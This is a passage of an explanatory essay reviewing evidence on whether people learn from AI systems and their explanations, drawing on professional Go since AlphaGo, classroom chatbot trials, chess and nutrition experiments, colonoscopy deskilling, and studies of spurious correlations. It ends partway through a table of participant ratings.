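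Both comparisons suggest that the programs caused the improvement, since it was largest among the people most likely to use them. But the comparisons don't show what these people learned. Young players might be more willing to accept a program's reasons, memorise its moves faster, or spend more hours with it.

The graph in Karlsson's essay shows that the average move got better, but not how the improvement was spread among players. The essay originally said that within a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest had been before AI. Karlsson corrected this after the writer Gwern pointed out that the bands on the graph showed uncertainty about the average player, not the range from weak players to strong ones.

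A more basic worry is that a program will give high marks to moves that resemble its own. Both studies used Leela Zero to rate moves, and many players had trained with Leela Zero. If it overrates certain openings, players who adopted them would seem to have improved without winning any more often. Using a different program to rate the moves helps only if the two don't share the same biases, and programs can certainly share weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97% of games by getting it to make serious blunders, and the same method worked against other programs. These opponents did not play Go well, though, so their games are a poor guide to how accurately KataGo rates professionals' moves.

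Game results are better evidence because they don't depend on a program's evaluation of moves. Choi and colleagues estimate that younger players' chances of winning rose by about 3 percentage points after the programs came out. This effect shrank when the researchers accounted for the improvement in younger players' moves, as one would expect if better moves helped them win. But every win is another player's loss, so game results can only show how players improved relative to each other.

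### Better judgment or a better memory?

Players could have improved just by memorising the programs' moves, in which case it would be hard to credit reasoning for the improvement. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) address this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

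The researchers evaluated moves with KataGo, which is also open source. They measured a move's quality as 100 minus the Human-AI Gap, so a move with a gap of 3.5 points scores 96.5. Average quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

They also measured a game's novelty by how early it reaches a novel move, the first move after which its sequence of moves matches no earlier game in the database. Almost every game has one. Novel moves tend to come later as the database grows, because there are more old games to match, but after 2016 they began to come earlier.

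The table, derived from the study's statistical estimates, shows how the quality of novel and non-novel moves changed. Every figure is relative to the quality of non-novel moves before the strong programs appeared.

| | Before strong programs | After strong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6. Novel moves are still slightly worse than other moves, but the gap has narrowed. Each game has only one novel move among as many as 60, so these moves account for very little of the overall improvement. The paper leaves the question of whether novelty caused the improvement to future research, although its title suggests that it did.

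The researchers tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' choices by looking for improvement where memory should not have helped. About 60% of players' moves differed from the one KataGo preferred, and these moves also got better. Players also improved on the moves they made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply. By move 21, 99% of games had become novel, so players almost never had a whole position to remember. Yet their play improved between moves 21 and 50 as well as at the start.

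Players may also have memorized novel moves from programs in private study. But novel moves came earlier in the game even when the researchers counted only those that differed from KataGo's choice. The trend also hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory so that moves copied from those games would no longer count as novel. At 60 moves a game, though, that is only about 10,000 games, and players may have studied many others.

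Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't explain all of the improvement, but this leaves open how much it does explain. A competitive Go player has argued that it could explain nearly all of it.

### A Go player's objection

In a post called *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale says that the tests are based on a misunderstanding of what Go players memorise. Go players learn joseki, which are standard sequences for one corner or side, whereas chess players may learn positions of the whole board. Early in a Go game the corners hardly affect one another, so a player can use a memorised joseki in one corner whatever has happened in the others. The whole-board position may therefore be new even if the player knows the sequence in every corner.

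In a practice game described in the post, both players had memorised every move they made, each for its part of the board, up to move 36. By then the game had been novel for 30 moves, according to a database of 80,000 games. In a typical tournament game, tuesdaybornwhale has to make at most five to ten real decisions before move 60. If so, the novelty of most games by move 21 doesn't show that the players have started to think for themselves.

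The objection also applies to the moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Early in the game, more than ten moves are often about equally good, and experts know most of them. A player may have memorised the program's third choice, or another program's first choice, and may still be in a position they have studied when an opponent plays such a move. These moves would get better if players learned which alternatives the programs rate highly.

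According to tuesdaybornwhale, the lack of improvement after move 60 matters most, since the opening rarely decides a game between strong players. The post concludes that programs have had a minimal effect on human performance. Players have copied the programs' openings without understanding them well enough to play better later in the game.

The criticism of the memorisation tests is convincing. Shin and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that their notion of novelty is rather simple for Go, and the tests rule out only memorising whole sequences and single best moves. But this doesn't mean that the improvement is minimal. A player who replaces a bad joseki with a good one plays a better opening, even if she learned the new joseki by heart. The rise in younger players' chances of winning suggests that such improvements affect results.

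The claim that play after move 60 has not improved is less secure, partly because of a flaw in the measure that tuesdaybornwhale points out. White receives extra points, called komi, to make up for Black's advantage in moving first. On an empty board, tuesdaybornwhale's computer gave White a 60% chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 and a 44% chance with 6.5, so a single point was worth 16 percentage points of win probability. Later in the game, when one side is usually well ahead, a point may be worth almost nothing, and a player with a 10% chance of winning can't lose another 15 percentage points. The measure therefore exaggerates early mistakes compared with late ones and could miss a real improvement in the late moves.

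Choi and colleagues give some evidence about the rest of the game. They found that the biggest mistake a player made in a game shrank by 4 to 7 percentage points after the programs came out. They also found that younger players improved more than older ones, by an average of 0.209 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.053 over the first 180. Multiplying each average by the number of moves suggests that about two thirds of the younger players' extra improvement came in the first 30 moves. That fits with players having learned mostly, though perhaps not only, openings.

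Choi and colleagues suggest that this pattern could arise from how often players see each position, an explanation that doesn't require any contrast between memory and understanding. A professional who plays 100 games with a program sees similar openings 100 times, but each game then develops differently, so she sees any particular later position only once. If players had learned general reasons from the programs, those reasons should have helped somewhat in these unfamiliar positions. The small improvement in later moves is therefore evidence against the view that players improved because they could see the programs' reasoning, although general lessons about the middle of the game may just be harder to learn.

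Later positions may also have become harder. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured what they call tension, which is high when the outcomes of many parts of the board depend on one another. They had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point, then added stones at random to see which estimates changed together. From this they built a network of groups of stones and contested areas, and measured tension as the network's largest eigenvalue, which rises when many of its parts are strongly linked.

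Professional games since 2016 have had more tension than games from 2000 to 2015. If players now face more complicated middle-game positions but lose no more win probability per move than before, they may have become better at handling them. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that players have improved within limits, since they still make more errors as fights build up.

The paper's title gives AI more credit than its data can support. Tension began to rise after 2008, when Go programs were still far weaker than professionals and AlphaGo was eight years away. It rose fastest from 2016 to 2019 and then settled at a high level. Random moves produce more tension than professional play for most of the game, and beginners' games have more than masters' games, so high tension is not in itself a sign of skill. Tension in professional games might have risen because players handle complexity better,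 or because they copy openings that lead to complicated positions.

### Imitation, and a rematch

In February 2026, Michelle Kim reported in MIT Technology Review (*AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*) that players now train to copy programs' moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasoning behind them. Shin, Kim and Kim had concluded nearly the opposite in 2020, that players improved because they could see the programs' reasoning. If players who study that reasoning every day still don't understand it, then either they gained little from seeing it or what they saw was not really the reasoning.

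Lee Sedol, who retired three years after his defeat, dislikes the change. In the article discussed in a forum thread (smatovic, 2026), he says that he learned Go as an art and that copying moves from an "answer key" is no longer art. The term is a fair description of a program that recommends a move for every position, but this program also shows students what would have happened if they had played a different move.

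Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo chooses the same move as the program over 37% of the time. This high rate of agreement is not enough to prove imitation, because two strong players will often find the same good move independently. In the study of games since 1950, about 40% of the first 60 moves matched KataGo's choice, and most of those games took place before KataGo existed. The two figures may cover different parts of the game or use different versions of the program, so they don't show that Shin copies less than anyone else. A comparison with his own games before 2017 would be more informative.

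Many people in Go worry that professionals are starting to play alike. Cerioli and colleagues mention earlier research in which board game players settled on fewer patterns after exposure to AI, and other work in which professional openings changed quickly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. Novelty can rise even as styles grow more similar. If everyone abandons the old openings for the same new ones, their games will differ from past games but resemble one another. The novelty measure also counts a game as new when two players reach a familiar position by an unfamiliar order of moves.

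In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul to mark ten years since Lee's match. The organisers gave him a two-stone handicap, which the game designer Frank Lantz, in *go lives*, calls a slight advantage, roughly equal to one extra move at the start. KataGo's estimate of the advantage was much larger. It estimated that Shin began the last game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he resigned the first game after a serious error in one corner, although his chance of winning had earlier passed 99%. He then won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

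Many experts had thought that winning even one game would be a success. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a professional of the highest rank, credited ten years of training with AI, saying that without it even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult for a human (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). He may be right, since he knows the game well and the studies also found improvement. But nobody played KataGo with a two-stone handicap in 2016, so there is no earlier result for comparison. Shin Jin-seo had also spent months studying KataGo, and he said afterwards that it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. A player who starts with a large lead can take advantage of that without having become much better at Go overall.

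Before the match, he had said that a human could not beat AI in an even game. After it, he said that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

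## Can people learn from explanations in chess, medicine and study?

The record of professional Go can't show how much players learned from the reasons they saw and how much from the moves, because nobody controlled what each player studied. An experimenter can show some people only the system's answers and others the answers with explanations, then test everyone on new cases without the system, so that nobody can score well just by copying or remembering.

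### Better with help, worse without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) shows how far students' scores with an AI system can differ from their scores without it. The study covered nearly a thousand students in maths classes at a Turkish high school. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was told to give hints without revealing the answer. The rest had only their books and notes.

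During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than students with books and notes, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without any help, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had used books and notes. GPT Tutor largely removed this harm, but its students' gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a crutch. Such chatbots usually write out the steps of a solution, so many of the students could have studied explanations. The experiment compares ready answers with hints, so it can't show what the explanations contributed. It also can't show that GPT Tutor did less harm only because it held back answers, since teachers had also given it correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

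Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who had AI help, even high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. So asking people whether an explanation taught them anything is about as unreliable as asking whether they trust a system.

Other research also suggests that students can learn less when they rely on AI. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) reviews studies in which students who depended too much on chatbots remembered less, and in which general-purpose tools harmed critical thinking when students used them without support designed for learning. FutureEd, an American education think tank, describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that learning requires. The paper has not yet been peer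 reviewed. This research is evidence that easy answers can harm learning, but it does not show whether explanations, in the right form, would make up for that harm.

### Explanations without a recommendation

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a given nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each fact came up in three questions, with different meals. The first question measured what participants already knew, the second came with help for some facts, and the third, always without help, measured what they had learned. The help came from a simulated "Meal Assistant". Participants read that it was right most of the time, though it was always right.

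In the first experiment, 251 people took part. For some randomly chosen facts, each participant saw the assistant's recommendation and a short explanation before choosing an answer. For the other facts, they had no assistant and were told only "Correct" or "Not quite" after answering. People chose better when they had the assistant, but their answers to the third question showed that they had learned no more about those facts than about the others.

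In the second experiment, 268 participants chose first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. This is one of the forcing functions that had reduced overreliance in the earlier experiment on replacing ingredients. It again led to better decisions but no learning, so making people commit to an answer first may protect them from bad advice without teaching them anything.

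In the third experiment, the assistant gave only the explanation. Participants read that avocados are a significant source of fat, and had to work out the answer from the two meals themselves. This time they made better decisions and also learned. Gajos and Mamykina ran the experiment with 221 people and got the same result when they repeated it with 300.

They suggest that people who have a recommendation don't need to think about the explanation, whereas people who have only the explanation must use it to reach a decision. They cite similar evidence from research on navigation. In one study, people using a map that showed their position found their way equally well with or without arrows telling them where to turn, but they learned less about the route with the arrows.

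The second experiment is more puzzling, because the participants also saw some facts without the assistant but with fuller feedback. For these, they again chose first, then saw whether they were right and read the kind of explanation the assistant gave. Earlier research had found that people learn from such feedback. The main difference is that with feedback, people know for certain when they have made a mistake, while the assistant's recommendation might be wrong. Perhaps people read an explanation more carefully when they know they have something to correct.

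These experiments come closer than the school study to testing explanations, but they have limits. Each compared one version of the assistant with no assistant, so none directly compared explanations given with a recommendation to explanations given without one. The final questions came in the same session as the lesson, so they give little evidence of what people would remember a week later. The explanations were also facts about food, not accounts of how a system had reached its answer. The researchers wrote everything in advance, so no system had reached an answer, and a teacher's remarks would have worked equally well.

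Learning that short credit histories go with missed payments might improve the bank loan officer's judgment, just as a fact about avocados improves a judgment about meals. Learning that the model gave account age a weight of 0.3 probably wouldn't help her.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. Most systems give what the researchers call unilateral explanations, which justify the system's choice without regard to what the user knows. In their contrastive alternative, the system predicts what a person would probably choose and explains why its own choice is different. Suppose the system recommends approving a loan applicant whom a loan officer would probably refuse because her credit history is short. A unilateral explanation would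 list her good income and punctual payments. A contrastive one would add that her credit history is short only because she moved to the country last year.

In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved participants' independent decisions more than unilateral ones did, and decisions made with the system's help were no less accurate. Of the experiments on learning described here, this one best isolates the effect of an explanation's content, because both groups received a recommendation and reasons. To show that either kind of explanation teaches more than a recommendation alone, the comparison would have to include people who saw only the recommendation.

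The result also seems to conflict with the meal experiments, where participants learned nothing from contrastive explanations that came with a recommendation. One possible reason is that each question in those experiments had only two answers, so the explanation always compared the right meal with the other one, whether or not the participant had been tempted by it. If explanations help by addressing a mistake the person was about to make, designers need data on human choices to know which mistakes people usually make. They can't get that data by examining how the system works.

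### Teaching beginners why a chess move is good

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested explanations drawn from a working system, Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. To evaluate a position, the version they used added up more than 100 weighted factors, such as how many legal moves a player has and how much danger the king is in. Das and Chernova wrote software that produces a feature attribution in words by picking out the factors that count most in favour of the best move and putting them into a sentence.

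They also made a second version that added facts the sum left out but human experts care about: whether the move captures a piece, gives check, or leads to checkmate.

Sixty people who knew the rules of chess but were not experts played short endgames on three consecutive days. Each day they played nine games, and the software offered help only in the middle three. In those games, one group got no help and the other three saw the best move highlighted. One of these three groups saw only the highlight, another also saw a sentence based on Stockfish's factors, and the third saw sentences that drew on both those factors and the experts' facts. Only the first three and last three games of each day counted towards the results.

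Das and Chernova measured how often people won, counting a draw or an unfinished game as half a win. They also ranked each move among all legal moves in the position, so the third best of 21 moves would score 90 out of 100.

Neither the people who had seen only the highlighted move nor those who had also seen the sentences based on Stockfish's factors did significantly better than people who had practised with no help. The group with the experts' facts won more games than both the group with no help and the group with only highlights. Its individual moves were significantly better only than those of the group with no help.

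Beginners learned little from the answers alone and more when the answers came with reasons, as supporters of explanation would hope. But each group had only about 15 people, and the group given the experts' facts did not do significantly better than the group given Stockfish's factors alone. So the experiment can't establish that the added facts made the difference.

If the experts' facts did help players, the finding is awkward for anyone who wants explanations to be faithful, because the sentences taken from Stockfish's own factors did not measurably help. Stockfish finds a checkmate by searching ahead, and the sum of factors doesn't record it, so an explanation built from the sum could leave out the most important thing about a winning move. The experts' facts supplied this missing information, which a chess teacher would have mentioned first. Some of them also nearly gave away the answer,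 because a player who knows that a move leads to mate within two or three moves knows roughly what to look for next.

People's impressions of their progress were again more positive than their results. After the first day, the group given the experts' facts agreed more strongly that they had improved than the groups given highlights or no help, but the groups' results did not yet differ significantly.

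### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A beginner can learn from a chess teacher most of what they could learn from Stockfish, but the hope for the best players in the world is that they can learn something from a program that no human knows. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such knowledge and teach it to four grandmasters, all current or former world chess champions.

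AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its network still contains many patterns that correspond to human chess concepts. The patterns that make a program strong may be less familiar to people. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network of grandmaster strength. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper ones.

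Schut and colleagues began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was only 75 Elo points ahead, so it would score about 61% against the weaker one. The differences between them came from what AlphaZero had learned late in training.

At each position AlphaZero explores many continuations, settles on one and rejects the others. Each layer of its network turns each position along the way into a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that is stronger all along the chosen continuation than along a rejected one. They represent the pattern as a vector v, a list with one weight for each activation, and solve this problem:

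minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) would satisfy the condition, because it gives 5 for the chosen line and 3 for the rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of v's entries, tends to produce vectors that are mostly zeros, so that each picks out something specific. The search has to exclude the all-zero vector, which would satisfy the condition trivially. The real layers are much larger, and one of the two that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations.

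Many vectors satisfy the condition for one position, so they added more rejected continuations that branched off at later moves. They also reversed the inequality to allow for plans whose purpose is to prevent something.

Most of the vectors were useless, and Schut and colleagues next discarded any that could not be taught. For each vector, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version less than 20% of the time in positions that fit the vector. They trained it on the finished version's moves in some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

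The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected the activations that positions from AlphaZero's games produce, and those that positions from grandmasters' games produce. From each collection they derived a set of basic patterns. They then tried to rebuild each vector by adding up patterns from one set, and measured how much was left over:

novelty = (error using patterns from human games) − (error using patterns from AlphaZero's games).

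Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if it fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates. Some human may still know the idea behind a vector that passed. They chose a numerical test partly because any description of a new concept in words will sound like concepts people already have.

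Each grandmaster received puzzles for three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and predicted continuation, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
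|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked Black into moving a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could give up the queen a few moves later for two less valuable pieces, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost. Provoking a weakness and giving up material are both familiar ideas. The grandmaster called a plan in another puzzle for the same concept "not natural". Their score on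 the concept rose from none out of four to two out of four.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and four players are too few for anything more. They report a statistically significant average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts and fell for two, with a total gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts once. The gain would still be larger than chance usually produces, but by a much smaller margin.

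The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers to these puzzles were usually strange moves, and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely with players who search for hidden ideas all the time. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, as they did with the early version of AlphaZero. Training that version on the positions for one concept also improved its choices in random positions, so some of what it learned may have been general, and the same may be true of the grandmasters.

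The grandmasters never saw an explanation in words. Schut and colleagues taught by example partly to avoid the ways generated descriptions can go wrong, and they admit that people may not see what the examples of a concept have in common. The study therefore tests well-chosen moves shown with their continuations, which is close to what Go players get from their programs. No group saw AlphaZero's moves without the continuations, so the study can't show whether the grandmasters learned from the moves or from the continuations. It adds to the Go evidence a way of choosing examples, since nobody picked these positions to illustrate an idea that people already knew. World champions may also need less explanation than other people. Das and Chernova's beginners gained little from seeing the best move, while these players could work out some of the reasons themselves.

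### Learning from a proof, or only confirming it

Mathematicians can be given a whole proof in words and symbols and still learn very little from it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Someone who accepts it knows that the theorem is true but may have no better idea why.

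Programs such as Lean now check every logical step of a proof, including proofs that AI systems write. If Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician has very good reason to believe the theorem without reading the proof. Lean's check confirms the theorem, but she has learned from the proof only if she can then do something she couldn't do before, such as use its main idea on another problem. A correct proof might contain such an idea, or it might consist of hundreds of unconnected calculations.

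Mathematicians' accounts of what they learned from a machine's proof deserve some weight, since hardly anyone else could judge. But such accounts can be wrong, and the students in Turkey thought they had learned more than they had. Better evidence would be theorems that mathematicians later prove by themselves using an idea they learned from a machine. The grandmasters were tested in a similar way, on puzzles that AlphaZero had not solved for them.

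### Doctors who had grown used to help

Experts can also lose skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks anything in the video that looks like a growth. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software after they had begun to use it.

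Before the AI software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this six-point fall. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

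This is the right kind of measurement because the system was off for every procedure in the comparison. But it compares earlier patients with later ones and has no control group of doctors who never used the software. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. For example, the centres performed many more colonoscopies after adopting the software, and busier doctors may miss more.

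The results do not all agree. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study a "reassuring signal" about colonoscopy with the same kind of software. Doctors might learn from seeing growths they would have missed, or they might search less carefully because they rely on the software. Both could happen in the same clinic, and which matters more could depend on the doctors' experience and how often they work without the software.

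Either way, this is evidence about giving doctors answers rather than explanations. A mark on the screen shows the doctor where to look, but not why the software picked out that tissue. A fair test of explanations would give some doctors the mark alone and others the mark with a description of the features that distinguish the growth from normal tissue. The meal experiments suggest adding a third group, in which the software describes what to look for and the doctor has to find it. That might teach more, but a growth that the doctor overlooks could become a cancer, so a hospital would have to be sure that patients in that group were no worse off.

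## Do explanations show whether a model will work in a new setting?

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the answer in a model's training data but not in a new setting, like the copyright mark on the photographs of horses. Developers usually test a model on examples from the same collection as its training data, so a model that relies on such a cue can still score well. Many researchers therefore argue that developers have to look at which features a model uses if they want to know whether it will fail elsewhere.

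Suppose a program classifies photographs, half of them of wolves and half of dogs, by answering "wolf" when there is snow and "dog" otherwise. Where its developers took their photographs, 90% of the wolves and 10% of the dogs stood on snow, so the program is right 90% of the time. In another place, half of the wolves and half of the dogs stand on snow, and the program's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. A second program that used the animals' appearance and was right 85% of the time in both places would have scored lower on the developers' test.

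An explanation that marked the snow would let the developers spot the problem before they used the program elsewhere, as long as they realised that the program shouldn't rely on snow. They could also spot it by testing the program on a small set of photographs from the second place. A program that is right half the time would get 15 or more out of 20 photographs right only about 2% of the time. Explanations are therefore most useful when developers can't get examples from the new setting or don't know what it will be.

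### The cases that raised the hope

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die came from a mid-1990s project to find out which patients could safely stay out of hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, their chance of giving a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home.

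Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a readable model, which adds up a curve for each fact about the patient and a few terms for pairs of facts. On data from 14,199 patients, it scored 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a less readable method. It also learned the asthma pattern. Its curves showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain too, and the researchers suspected these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. Doctors can delete or redraw such curves.

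The model also gave a lower risk to patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, nobody had measured. Doctors probably skip this test when a patient looks healthy. The cue would fail at a hospital that tests everyone, and developers could see the failure in that hospital's records. They could not test the asthma pattern this way, because it would be unethical to withhold intensive care from asthmatics to see what happened. The readable model therefore revealed a danger that developers could not have tested for. For the same reason, they could not test whether a doctor's correction to the asthma curve was the right size.

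The pattern is a fault only for some purposes, as those who put testing first point out. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tried to get similar warnings about models that nobody can read. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by removing some of the words, and fits a weighted sum to the model's predictions on those copies. The weights serve as feature attributions.

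Researchers used LIME on a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. The program sorted 94% of the test messages correctly, but the explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. To test the program in a new setting, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. The program sorted only 57.3% of them correctly. A version trained without many of the misleading words sorted 69.0% of the web pages correctly, although it had scored only 88.6% on the original test.

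Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited people online who knew a little about religion but were not machine learning experts. Participants saw explanations from both versions side by side and had to choose the one that would do better in the real world. They usually chose correctly, even though the worse version had better test scores. In another experiment, participants read the worse version's explanations and marked words to remove. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes, the retrained programs did much better on the web pages, which none of the participants had seen.

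This is good evidence that explanations can be a better guide than test scores when the cue is obviously irrelevant. It doesn't show how much the explanations helped beyond the messages themselves, because everyone saw both. But Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of the mistakes a program made on the same collection and didn't notice the problem.

For their best-known experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then had it label ten new photographs and showed the results to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight labels were right, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

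| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students learned what the classifier was using, but it is less clear that they became better at judging classifiers, because they never saw a good one. The results would look the same if explanations had made them suspicious of every classifier.

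Researchers often call this kind of fault a "Clever Hans" effect. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was a horse who seemed to understand human language but was responding to the faces of his questioners. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the program that recognised horses by a mark on the photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard collection of 9,963 images carried the mark, and nobody had noticed. A neural network trained on the same collection also scored well, but its heat maps highlighted the horse and rider.

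Lapuschkin and colleagues tested what the heat maps suggested by editing pictures. When they cut the mark out of horse pictures, the program's confidence in its answer fell sharply, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the mark onto a picture of a Ferrari, the program's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the program relied on the mark, without any data from a new setting.

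The network had its own fault. It recognised aeroplanes partly by a plain blue border, because it accepted only square images and software added borders to the others. People had examined heat maps for all 20 kinds of object in the collection without noticing this. The researchers found it only when they used software to sort the heat maps into groups with similar patterns. An explanation can therefore contain evidence of a fault that people miss when they examine it.

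### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a cue that the user has no reason to look for. They planted a cue in one class of training images, such as a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background. They then added the cue to new images outside that class. They called a model spurious if the cue switched its answer to the class it was planted in more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

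The researchers tested heat maps, scores for how much a model depends on a concept that the user names, and lists of the training images that most influenced an answer. The heat maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and examined images that contained it. An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, and on those images no method reliably distinguished models that relied on the tag from normal ones.

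Blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. Heat maps show which parts of an image affect a model's output, which helps little when the cue is a quality of the whole background. Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly noted that highlighted patches can't explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro".

The heat maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For photographs of dogs, the four kinds of heat map scored 0.71 to 0.88 with a model that relied on the tag, and 0.73 to 0.81 with a model that ignored it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not have known which model she had. To find out, she would have to remove the tag and run the image again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses.

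200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
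| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
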